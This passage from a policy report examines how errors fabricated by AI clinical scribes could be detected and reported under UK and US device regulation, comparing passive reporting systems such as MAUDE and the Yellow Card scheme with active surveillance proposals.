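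The provision on trends may be the most useful one for scribes. An invented two-week follow-up would rarely be a serious incident, so the manufacturer would usually not have to report it individually. But under the MHRA's *Guidance on implementation* (2025), the manufacturer must assess and record the failure. If such failures become significantly more common or more severe, and the change could upset the product's balance of risk and benefit, the manufacturer must send the MHRA a trend report. The agency could therefore learn that a software update had tripled the number of invented follow-ups, even if none of them hurt anyone.

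The plan must also produce "an accurate characterisation of the performance of the device". Complaints alone cannot do that for a scribe, so a strict regulator might expect the manufacturer to compare samples of notes with their recordings. Under the regulations, however, surveillance should also be proportionate to risk, so the manufacturer of a Class I scribe could plausibly argue that a complaints inbox and a user survey are enough. The manufacturer must summarise its findings within three years of launch and at least every three years after that, by which time it may have replaced the language model several times.

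The regulations do little to bring more failures to manufacturers' attention. The summary of changes in the MHRA's *Post-market surveillance requirements for medical devices* (2025) lists duties for manufacturers, their representatives and the bodies that certify devices, but none for hospitals or clinicians. When the MHRA receives a report from a user, it can pass it to the manufacturer, which must then investigate and either submit its own report or explain why the event does not qualify. The agency can overrule that explanation. This gives a user's report an advantage over a complaint that goes only to the vendor, but the process depends on someone sending that report to the MHRA.

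The rules also cover few scribes. In November 2025, before the MHRA confirmed that ordinary summarising scribes are not devices, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed 118 products marketed as AI scribes. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the researchers could find just six of those on the MHRA's register. A doctor who discovers an invented allergy in a scribe's note may struggle to tell whether device reporting applies.

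### Reporting routes outside device law

In August 2026 the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI opened a reporting route that does not depend on a product's legal status. ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and it now explicitly asks for reports of AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe there is a hazard, they notify the manufacturer and may publish an alert, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. The pharmacist in the allergy case could use this route without knowing whether the scribe was a device. But ECRI can only encourage a manufacturer to fix the problem.

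ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had seen an error. 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, so they don't measure how many notes were wrong. They also cover every kind of AI tool, though respondents encountered scribes most often. If people responsible for safety can't tell whether they have seen an error, a channel that relies on them to recognise AI errors will probably miss many.

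US hospitals can also send safety reports to a *patient safety organization*, a federally certified body that looks for patterns in reports from health care providers. The one run by ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has collected more than 8 million reports. Federal law generally keeps this material confidential and out of lawsuits, which makes it easier for a hospital to admit a mistake. But the confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to find out how often a particular scribe appears in the reports.

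Some hospitals have changed their incident systems. MedStar's lets staff indicate that AI may have contributed to a safety problem. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag and has an inbox for AI problems that do not involve safety. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports and work with the people responsible for each tool to find the cause. These reviewers could catch the pharmacist's mistaken assumption about a mix-up between patients, but only if the pharmacist reports the entry. Catching it would be harder if the scribe belonged to an unconnected family practice.

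Healthcare Innovation also reports that Ratwani doubts federal policy could keep up with AI. He suggests that a public-private partnership could evaluate the tools instead. But he wants vendors to share responsibility for failures. Contracts for electronic record systems typically protect the vendor and leave the liability with the health care provider, and he sees AI contracts doing the same.

Local NHS incident systems in England cover scribes whether or not they are devices, and feed a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. If the product is a device, NHS England asks the organisation to send a Yellow Card as well. It also tells buyers to clarify how they and the supplier will detect, report and manage serious incidents caused by product errors. A trust could use its contract to require the supplier to disclose failures found elsewhere, which would create a reporting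 duty without relying on device law. But each buyer would have to negotiate that clause itself, and a small general practice has little bargaining power.

### England's safety inquiry

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, opened an investigation into hospital scribes in August 2026 after people it consulted, including representatives of national bodies, raised possible safety problems. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating while the safety implications are "not fully understood", and that published work has focused more on efficiency than on risk. It also reports signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to provide confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

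The investigators will study how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what risks they create, and who people believe is accountable for their safety, both locally and nationally. Their report, expected in summer 2027, will focus on acute hospital care for adults, so it may reveal little about general practice, where the invented allergy in the example began. HSSIB's future is also in some doubt. James Titcombe, chief executive of the charity Patient Safety Watch, warns that health care may lose its capacity for this kind of system-wide investigation just when that capacity is most needed.

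### Failures that nobody notices

People can report only the failures they notice, which limits all these proposals, but their reports can help find failures that others missed. Suppose an update makes a scribe invent a penicillin allergy in one of every 2,000 drafts, and its users produce 200,000 drafts a month, so 100 drafts a month contain the error. If clinicians delete 60 of these invented allergies and report one in ten of those they delete, six reports will arrive in the first month. Each clinician may have seen only one mistake, but a person who received all six reports could recognise a pattern and search for the 40 invented allergies still in patients' records.

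Reporting scribe failures works best if the reports reach the same place. Six reports divided among ECRI, the FDA, a patient safety organization and three hospitals would look like isolated mistakes. Requiring vendors to collect and disclose failures would help, because the vendor is the one party that all its customers have in common.

The argument is weaker for plausible errors. An invented allergy may contradict what the patient remembers, but an invented normal reflex test is unlikely to contradict anything. Reports would therefore overrepresent conspicuous errors. A vendor that relied on the reports to decide what to fix could make its notes look more trustworthy while leaving the plausible errors, which are more dangerous, in place.

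A duty to report only known failures could discourage vendors from looking for errors, because a company that never checks notes against recordings will have less to report than a careful competitor. Great Britain's requirement to collect information proactively partly corrects this incentive.

Clinicians have their own reasons not to report scribe errors. A doctor who reports a fabrication in a signed note also admits missing it. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026), a list of the year's ten leading patient safety concerns, ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth. Confidential channels may make doctors more willing to report, but doctors still can't report errors they never noticed.

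Ratwani calls MedStar's reporting mechanism "a weak solution" that will not catch much. MedStar keeps it because staff need some way to raise problems immediately. It is also developing a programme to test its AI tools at regular intervals, whether or not staff report problems.

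## The case for active surveillance, and who would run it

Supporters of active surveillance want regulators and health systems to check medical products routinely, as MedStar plans to do with its AI tools, and to treat reports of problems as a supplement. This argument applies strongly to scribes, because people can't report fabrications they haven't noticed. But most supporters have drugs, implants or diagnostic software in mind, and some of their methods don't work for clinical notes.

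A March 2025 BMJ editorial, "Active postmarketing device surveillance as a legislative priority", argued for active surveillance of medical devices. It accompanied a study of manufacturers' late adverse event reports to the FDA. According to BMJ Group's summary, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the editorial accepts that the MAUDE database can usefully support active surveillance, particularly if manufacturers fix some of the problems identified in the study, but considers active surveillance "using data from routine health encounters" essential to making devices safer.

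### How Sentinel monitors drugs

The FDA already has a system of this kind for drugs, called Sentinel, which Congress required in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep their own data but convert them to a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay looks the same in every database. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, it sends each partner the same analysis program. The partners run it on their own computers and return totals, such as how many people started the drug and how many later went to the hospital with a bleed. Individual patients' records generally stay where they are. Because the program counts everyone who took the drug, the FDA can calculate the rate of bleeding and compare it with the rate for another drug.

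Dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010, shows why the denominator matters. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking it. Those reports could not show whether dabigatran was riskier than warfarin, the older alternative, because doctors expect bleeding with warfarin and seldom report it. In 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A later FDA study of Medicare patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

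### The slow start on devices

Congress extended the requirement to medical devices in 2012. Twelve years later, the FDA had not begun monitoring any device through the new system, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The FDA had funded a coordinating centre, which recruited 19 health systems and other organisations to a research network and built a way to analyse their data without moving patients' records. The FDA planned to start with two products by December 2024: duodenoscopes, which are flexible tubes with a known infection problem, and devices for removing gallbladders, such as surgical robots. It then hoped to add four devices a year in 2025 and 2026.

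The FDA wanted data on at least 10 million patients for the first stage. By April 2024 the centre and its contractor had started approaching 14 possible data partners and signed up one.

One obstacle was that hospitals and insurers rarely record which device a patient received. The FDA can make manufacturers put an identification code on a device, but cannot make hospitals enter the code in a patient's record. Some pilot studies could not go ahead because researchers could not find enough patients with a given device.

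Money was another difficulty. The FDA put the cost of the system at $8 million a year and planned to spend $5 million from its existing budget. It asked Congress for the other $3 million and did not get it. Each data partner would cost between $600,000 and $1 million a year, so six partners, the maximum planned for the first stage, could take up most of the $8 million. The FDA also proposed using some of the fees device companies pay it, as it has been able to do with drug companies' fees since 2002, but industry did not agree to this in the negotiations for the 2022 renewal of the fee program.

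It is unclear whether the FDA met its December 2024 target or added devices afterwards. The current fee arrangement lasts until 2027, and the agency can ask for the money again at the next renewal.

### What a system like Sentinel could find in scribes' notes

Even a finished device system would miss most fabrications. Sentinel works well for events that leave a clear trace in billing data, such as a hospital stay, but an invented diagnosis produces the same billing code as a real one. Identifying the device is also likely to be harder for scribes than for implants, because an analyst would need to know which notes came from a scribe and which software version drafted them.

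Such a system could still catch a crude failure. In the earlier example, a faulty update leaves 40 invented penicillin allergies a month in patients' records, out of 200,000 notes. Suppose doctors normally add 400 new penicillin allergies in that many notes. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about 20 in either direction, so a rise to 440 would look suspicious, and a second month like it would justify a search. Invented normal reflex tests would produce no visible rise, because doctors record so many real ones. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare notes with recordings, which the FDA's device network does not collect.

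### The UK's National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), a health technology news article, reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of the respondents, 73% thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% said postmarket surveillance needed more work. People who answer a call for evidence usually have a stake in the subject, so these figures are weak evidence of wider opinion.

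The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants the agency to authorise new AI models in stages, which it compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product stayed in service. The public could search for safety information about a specific device, including incidents, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

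HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting when it deteriorates. The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme and could fine companies that broke the rules. Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would state which risk controls each side is responsible for, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after deployment.

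The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first steps for each. On the same day, the MHRA invited applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing AI devices under supervision. That phase will focus on postmarket surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

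These plans may do little for ordinary scribes, because a scribe that only summarises consultations is not a device under the MHRA's July guidance. The MHRA's announcement mentions voice technology as a way of freeing up clinicians' time, but describes continuous monitoring as being for "AI-enabled medical devices". HTN describes the performance reports in the same terms.

Other parts of the Commission's work might affect such a scribe indirectly. Its remit included accountability and how organisations govern AI, and a hospital could apply its advice on contracts to any product. The Commission also recommended updating the definition of a medical device, which could bring summarising scribes under the monitoring rules or confirm that they fall outside them. For scribes that are already devices, the recommendation on Class I products may be the most relevant. The Commission found that regulators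 have a limited understanding of the risks of these products because manufacturers declare Class I status themselves, and it suggested that some of them need more scrutiny before use.

### The FDA asks how to measure AI in use

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in clinical use. It was particularly interested in performance drift, where a device's results change over time, for example because its patients differ from those in its training data. More than 100 organisations and individuals replied, according to MedTech Dive.

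Device companies did not want a new framework, and AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, argued that quality-system rules already provide for surveillance after sale. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed what these rules cover, including customer feedback, complaints and faulty products. Most of this is passive surveillance, though Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers also study device logs. For a scribe, logs could show how often doctors delete a sentence from a draft, but not how often they overlook a false one.

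A "locked" language model, which does not change by itself after release, can still fabricate from its first day in use, and the vendor can replace it at the next update. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may not need monitoring, which makes some sense for drift but does not address these two risks.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) agreed that AI devices need monitoring, for reasons including hallucinations, bias and drift, and said that vendors should do it. It wants manufacturers' duties to rise with risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It also noted that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI, and asked the agency to add categories for these risks. A category for fabricated content would let an analyst find such reports without reading thousands of malfunction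 descriptions.

However, the AHA advised the FDA to focus the new monitoring on AI tools for diagnosis and treatment and to leave out decision support and administrative tools. Most vendors would classify a documentation scribe as administrative, so the stronger monitoring that hospitals have asked for would probably exempt one of the AI tools they use most.

Patients asked for measures that reflect what happens to them. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, wrote that people experience a device's mistake as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about a changed care plan, and that traditional measures rarely record these effects. An invented referral in a scribe's note causes this kind of harm.

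The argument over responsibility continued in October 2026, when the FDA was collecting comments on a newer paper about generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups again argued that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for manufacturers to be held accountable, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

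### The FDA's power to order a study

The FDA can already compel some active surveillance under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets it order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. In principle, it could order a scribe vendor to compare a sample of notes with their recordings and submit the results.

The power would apply to few scribes, if any. It covers only Class II and Class III devices, so it excludes the lowest-risk devices and software outside the device definition. A device also qualifies only if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the FDA expects significant use in children, it is a long-term implant, or it supports life outside a hospital. Only the first two conditions could plausibly fit a scribe. To rely on the first, the FDA would need some evidence that fabrications cause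 grave harm, and nobody is likely to have good evidence of that until someone has done the kind of study the order would require. The agency also generally cannot require more than 36 months of surveillance without the manufacturer's agreement.

The FDA also says it lacks the resources to expand this surveillance much, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health policy think tank. The paper cites Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who has said the agency cannot oversee AI after sale without help from the private sector.

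### Vendor, hospital, regulator or independent body

The table compares four possible operators of a surveillance system for scribes.

| Operator | Access to data | Incentive | Cost | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Drafts, software versions and any stored recordings, across all its customers; little about patients' later care | Avoid lawsuits and lost customers, but also avoid publicising errors | Can spread it across customers through the price | None over hospitals beyond the contract |
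| Hospital | Signed notes and later care of its own patients; recordings only if the scribe keeps them | Protect patients and limit liability, but a bad result exposes its own clinicians' review | Staff time, which weighs most on small organisations | Whatever its contract gives it |
| Regulator | Mostly what manufacturers and users send | Protect the public | Needs taxes or industry fees | Strong over device manufacturers, very little over vendors of other software |
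| Independent body | Only what hospitals and vendors agree to share, in most cases | No product to defend, but may depend on its funders | Needs a long-term funder | Usually none |

Vendors could detect a faulty update fastest, since they see drafts from every customer and know when the software changed. But a vendor that measures its own error rate also decides what counts as an error, and a lenient definition would improve its figures. A hospital has no interest in the product's reputation and can see whether a false entry affected later care, but it cannot tell whether other hospitals have the same problem.

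An independent body could apply one review standard to every product, but would struggle to get data. The FDA's coordinating centre had federal money and eight years to build relationships, but had only one partner for its first surveillance project. England's HSSIB is an exception because it can legally require people to hand over information, but it investigates selected problems and does not monitor products continuously. Private companies can monitor continuously. Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in the NHS, says that performance can change once a system is in routine use, though the company has a commercial interest in more monitoring.

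A sensible arrangement would probably have hospitals compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, an independent body set the review standard and pool the results, and vendors pay for the surveillance and disclose each software change. Buyers would have to enforce this for scribes that are not devices. NHS England could make participation a condition of joining its supplier registry, as it once did with Class I status. American hospitals buy separately, so the largest health systems would have to ask for similar terms and hope that vendors extended them to other buyers.

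### Objections, and a narrower plan

Checking notes takes skilled labour. If a clinician takes ten minutes to compare one note with its recording, 500 notes a month would take about 83 hours, roughly half a full-time job. A four-doctor practice could not find that time, though a large hospital could. The AHA warns that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor AI at all. Jennifer Dixon is chief executive of the Health Foundation, a British health charity that did research for the National Commission. She said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale it now needs.

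Pooling would answer much of this objection. Fifty practices that each checked ten notes would also produce 500, and each would spend less than two hours a month. They would have to use the same product and the same review standard, and someone would have to organise them. Their combined results would give a reasonably good description of the scribe but almost no information about any single practice.

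Privacy is harder to settle, because a reviewer who checks a scribe's note has to listen to the consultation or read its transcript. Sentinel's partners can answer a question about bleeding without anyone reading a patient's file. Patients tell doctors things they would not want a vendor's auditor to hear. Keeping reviewers inside the hospital and sending out only totals would reduce the intrusion, but somebody would still have to store the recording until the check, and it could leak in the meantime.

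Surveillance could also weaken competition. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the FDA's developing approach to AI, including the growing burden of postmarket surveillance, favours established companies and speeds up consolidation. If every scribe vendor had to fund audits, a start-up with ten customers would feel the cost more than Microsoft would. Fees based on the number of notes would ease that problem.

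Coleman and Pencina take these costs seriously and propose monitoring a device only if it poses a medium to high risk of harm and its outputs can vary when its inputs stay the same. Some of these devices would be retested at intervals using the manufacturer's original tests, and less often if the results stayed stable. Where the variation is built into the program, health systems would instead collect data on errors and safety events in real use, partly through their electronic records. They would share totals, without patients' details, in a voluntary registry for everyone using the same device. Health systems, manufacturers and technology companies would run the registry, while the FDA would set broad goals and receive alerts about worrying trends.

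They expect manufacturers to join because a device failure can lead to lawsuits and damage a company's reputation. This may be too optimistic for scribes. A vendor whose terms make the signing doctor responsible for every note has less to fear from a lawsuit. Vendors could also lose customers if a registry revealed their error rates, so those with the worst products would have the most reason to stay out.

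A language model can write two different notes from one recording, so a scribe would easily meet the test for variable outputs. But the proposal covers medical devices and measures risk partly by FDA class, and an ordinary documentation scribe has no class. Hospitals could still set up the same kind of registry for scribes, because a voluntary registry does not require the FDA to call the product a device.

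## What passive device reports can and cannot show

If the FDA classed every scribe as a medical device, vendors would have to report serious failures. Fabrications would then start to appear among the agency's device reports, but people might still not recognise the problem. Detailed studies of reports on pumps, implants and other devices give a fair idea of what the system would catch and miss.

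### How many failures go unreported

A failure enters the database only if someone notices it, connects it to the device, knows where to report it and takes the time to do so. Nobody can directly count unreported failures, so every estimate of underreporting is indirect.

The broadest estimate comes from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which pooled surveys that asked health professionals about their own experience. About 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device (16 studies, 4,881 people), but only about 17% had ever reported one (17 studies, 5,373 people). Results varied so much between studies that neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital.

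Together, these figures suggest that roughly four in ten people who had encountered an event had reported at least one. A nurse who saw ten failures and reported one still counts as someone who reports, so the share of events reported is probably much lower, though the surveys cannot show by how much.

Some staff do not know that a reporting system exists. In *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, a survey of intensive care nurses at a Saudi teaching hospital, more than 66% had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system.

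Another way to estimate underreporting is to compare the number of reports before and after reporting becomes easier. *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* describes a hospital that set up a formal reporting process in May 2011 and an electronic form at the end of that year. Staff filed five reports in 2010, one in 2011 and 30 in 2012. If devices failed about equally often in all three years, staff reported at most one failure in six in 2010 and one in 30 in 2011. The true shares were probably lower, since staff are unlikely to have reported every failure in 2012. But these are small numbers from one hospital, and new equipment could explain part of the rise.

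None of these estimates covers software alone. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under product codes for software that is a device in its own right. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports on all devices over the same period, about 24,000 times as many. The software count could be low because few such products were in use, because they seldom failed, or because users seldom noticed the failures.

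Users report software faults that interrupt their work, and many of these occur inside physical devices. openFDA, the FDA's public data service, lists 11,850 reports coded as a "computer software problem" received between late April and late August 2026. A fabricated sentence in a scribe's note doesn't interrupt the user's work, so the survey figures are probably too optimistic for scribes, though nobody has measured the difference.

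### One expected report from a million notes

Suppose clinicians sign a million notes in a year, and 100 of them contain a fabrication that affects care. If each of these notes has a 1% chance of producing a report, the expected number of reports is 100 × 0.01, or one. The probability of no reports is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The 1% reporting rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the result for other rates, assuming each fabrication is independent of the others.

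| Share of fabrications reported | Expected reports | Chance of no reports | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters because a single report is easy to dismiss as an oddity. At a 1% reporting rate, the regulator has only about a one-in-four chance of receiving two or more reports to compare. Receiving no reports would be weak reassurance, because the chance of that would still be 5% if the notes contained about 300 care-affecting fabrications instead of 100.

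Even 1% may be an overestimate, because someone has to discover the fabrication after the signing clinician has missed it, and then trace it to the scribe. In the earlier example of invented penicillin allergies, all six reports came from clinicians who had caught the error in draft. Reporting works much better for errors caught at that stage than for those that influence treatment.

### Why a doubling of reports is hard to interpret

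The number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = number of notes × fabrications per note × share of fabrications reported

The FDA would see only the resulting number of reports, which is why the missing denominator is such a problem. In the table, several quite different changes double that number, and one serious deterioration leaves it unchanged.

| What happens | Notes | Fabrications per million notes | Share reported | Expected reports |
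|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Doctors use the scribe twice as much | 2 million | 1,000 | 1% | 20 |
| A news story makes doctors more alert | 1 million | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| A faulty update doubles the error rate | 1 million | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| The scribe improves while publicity grows | 1 million | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| The scribe gets worse while doctors tire of reporting | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |

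If each user wrote as many notes as before, the growth in scribe use that Doximity found among American physicians over nine months would by itself increase the number of reports by about 45%.

Report counts can rise and fall quickly as attention to device problems changes. The Saudi regulator received 26 device reports in 2011, 410 in 2012 and 68 in 2013. Changes in device safety are unlikely to explain swings that large. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, counts may change after publicity about a technology or when a company changes its reporting process, even if the events occur just as often. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a 2026 analysis of MAUDE reports on a blood pressure treatment, lists such "stimulated reporting" among the database's weaknesses and avoids comparing the competing products quantitatively.

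The same caution would apply when comparing two competing scribes. A vendor with a prominent "report an error" button would probably collect more complaints than one with a hard-to-find contact form, so its scribe might look more dangerous.

Researchers sometimes obtain a denominator elsewhere. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer of the spacer, a gel that doctors inject before radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Scribe vendors could provide a better denominator, since their systems presumably count every note they draft. If a regulator required those counts, it could calculate the number of reports per million notes. But it still would not know how many fabrications occurred, because the share that people report would remain unknown. In the first example, one report per million notes would correspond to 100 care-affecting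 fabrications.

### Reports written by manufacturers

Manufacturers submit more than 95% of MAUDE reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). When a doctor complains to a company, the company decides whether the event is reportable, whether to call it a death, an injury or a malfunction, and which codes describe the problem. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, which analyses 14 years of reports, describes a separate "manufacturer narrative" in which the company can comment on the incident and any follow-up.

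Manufacturers are well placed to do this work because they receive complaints from many hospitals and can examine a returned device in ways that its users can't. A pharmacist who finds an odd entry in an allergy list doesn't have the recording, the transcript or the software version behind it, but a scribe vendor might be able to look them up.

A report can alarm a manufacturer's customers or help someone who is suing the company. This can affect the record without anyone lying, because an employee classifying a borderline complaint can choose the milder category and defend the choice. According to MedTech Dive, reports often miscategorise patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Companies sometimes hold reports back altogether. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and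 ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA.

*FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, a critique by the think tank CEPR, concludes that manufacturers' control over reporting "severely undercounts harm". Harm does seem to be undercounted, but for the reasons above nobody knows by how much. Most complaints about scribes would be borderline, like the one about the invented penicillin allergy.

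### How late the reports arrive

The best evidence on late reporting is *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), the BMJ study that prompted the March 2025 editorial in favour of active surveillance. It examined 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports described 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions. For each one, the researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

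| Time from manufacturer's notification to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group announced that manufacturers had missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports, but that total includes the reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) were definitely late, including reports of 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived after more than six months.

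Three companies filed more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) filed 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. Just 13 devices accounted for more than half of the total. The researchers consider prompt reporting feasible because most manufacturers file far fewer late reports.

A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of two million service records after a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints the company had held back. If so, BD had evidence of a great many reportable events but did not recognise it until it searched its records. Scribe vendors could likewise have evidence of fabrications in stored drafts that nobody has compared with the recordings.

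Late reports can also create false patterns. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. On-time reports about it arrived steadily throughout the study period, but every late one arrived in the month the company issued a recall. Anyone counting reports by date of receipt would have seen a sudden rise in failures, though the failures had happened earlier. For a scribe, a six-month delay might also mean that the vendor had replaced the faulty model before the FDA learned of the fault.

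The study relies on dates that manufacturers supplied, and it cannot show why they reported late or whether the delays hurt anyone. The 71% figure may also be too favourable, because some urgent events must be reported within five working days and the database does not identify them. High-risk Class III devices had a larger share of late reports (22.4%) than low-risk Class I devices (6.9%), but vendors of Class I scribes would not necessarily report promptly.

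More importantly for scribes, the study measures reporting delay from the date the manufacturer learns of the event. In the case of the invented penicillin allergy, eight months passed before the false entry affected the patient's treatment, and the vendor might never have heard about it. Even if manufacturers filed every report on time, that delay would be no shorter.

Everhart and colleagues suggest remedies including warning letters, stronger enforcement, mandatory notification dates on electronic reports, and a public list of the manufacturers or devices with the most late reports. These would help with failures that companies already know about. The researchers also want the United States to develop active surveillance, partly because late reports tend to arrive in large batches. Everhart told Schneider that the FDA "can't really stop it until after it happens".

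### What summary reporting hid

From 1997 to June 2019, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme also let manufacturers with an exemption report well-known problems with particular devices in quarterly spreadsheets, instead of filing a separate report for each event. The exemptions did not cover deaths, except certain sudden deaths in people who had had an artificial heart valve for at least five years.

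A reviewer learns little from the thousandth report of a familiar fault, and an FDA spokeswoman defended the programme in KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* as a more efficient way to review events. But the spreadsheets did not fit MAUDE's format, so doctors and researchers who searched the public database could not see them. In 2017 alone, the programme took in more than 480,000 reports of injuries or malfunctions, roughly half the number of device records MAUDE holds for that year (about 939,000).

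In 2017 the FDA began to require a companion report in MAUDE that gave the total number of events in each spreadsheet. The public could see these reports, but not the individual events. After ending the programme, the agency published more than six million of the old records, which it still keeps separate from MAUDE.

A BMJ study published in November 2026 found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reports under exemptions it never made public (Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*). Manufacturers coded 57% of these reports as having no identified device or use problem, and in 38% they entered "insufficient information" for the device problem. Eleven percent of the reports were wrongly marked as covering only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

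If scribes became devices, fabrication would be an obvious candidate for summary reporting, since the old programme covered "well-known and well-characterized events" and the MHRA already describes fabrication as a well-known behaviour of generative AI. A vendor might then report in one line that its product had produced 1,200 fabrications in a quarter, without specifying whether the scribe had invented follow-up appointments or drug allergies. Summaries could still be useful if they separated these errors and gave the number of notes, but the FDA's record so far is a reason to be wary.

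### Duplicates, thin descriptions and unproven causes

One event can appear in the database several times, because the FDA creates a separate record for each source that reports it. If a hospital, a vendor and a pharmacist all reported the same invented allergy, there would be three records. Before releasing the data, the agency also removes the identities of the reporters and the hospital where the event occurred. This protects reporters but makes it harder for outsiders to tell that three similar records describe one patient.

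A few duplicate reports make little difference for a common device fault, but they could make a single case look like a cluster when a failure produces only one or two reports a year. Checking reports by hand can reduce this problem, but it is only practical with a fairly small set. In the study of the blood pressure treatment, a manual check found no definite duplicates.

Many reports contain too little detail to be useful. In the openFDA data from late April to late August 2026, 72,988 reports carried the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem. The code for insufficient information about the problem appeared 17,981 times, and the code for no appropriate code being available appeared 15,295 times. These counts may overlap, since one report can carry several codes. The most common codes describe physical or measurement failures, such as dental and other implants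 failing to bond with bone, or readings that are too low.

A useful report about a scribe error would include the false sentence, the matching part of the recording, the software version and an account of how the error changed the patient's care. A doctor could put all of this in the free-text description, but the form might not prompt them to. The new AI categories that the American Hospital Association proposed would not make a vague report more informative.

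Even a detailed report does not prove that the device caused the harm. The FDA accepts reports of suspected links because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning. Kenner cites an earlier count by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists of nearly 83,000 deaths between 2008 and 2017 with a suspected link to a device, but this count does not show how many of those deaths devices caused. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, a 2026 study of products including those that apply heat to the body, found that records coded as deaths included allegations about house fires that needed further investigation before anyone could attribute the deaths to the product.

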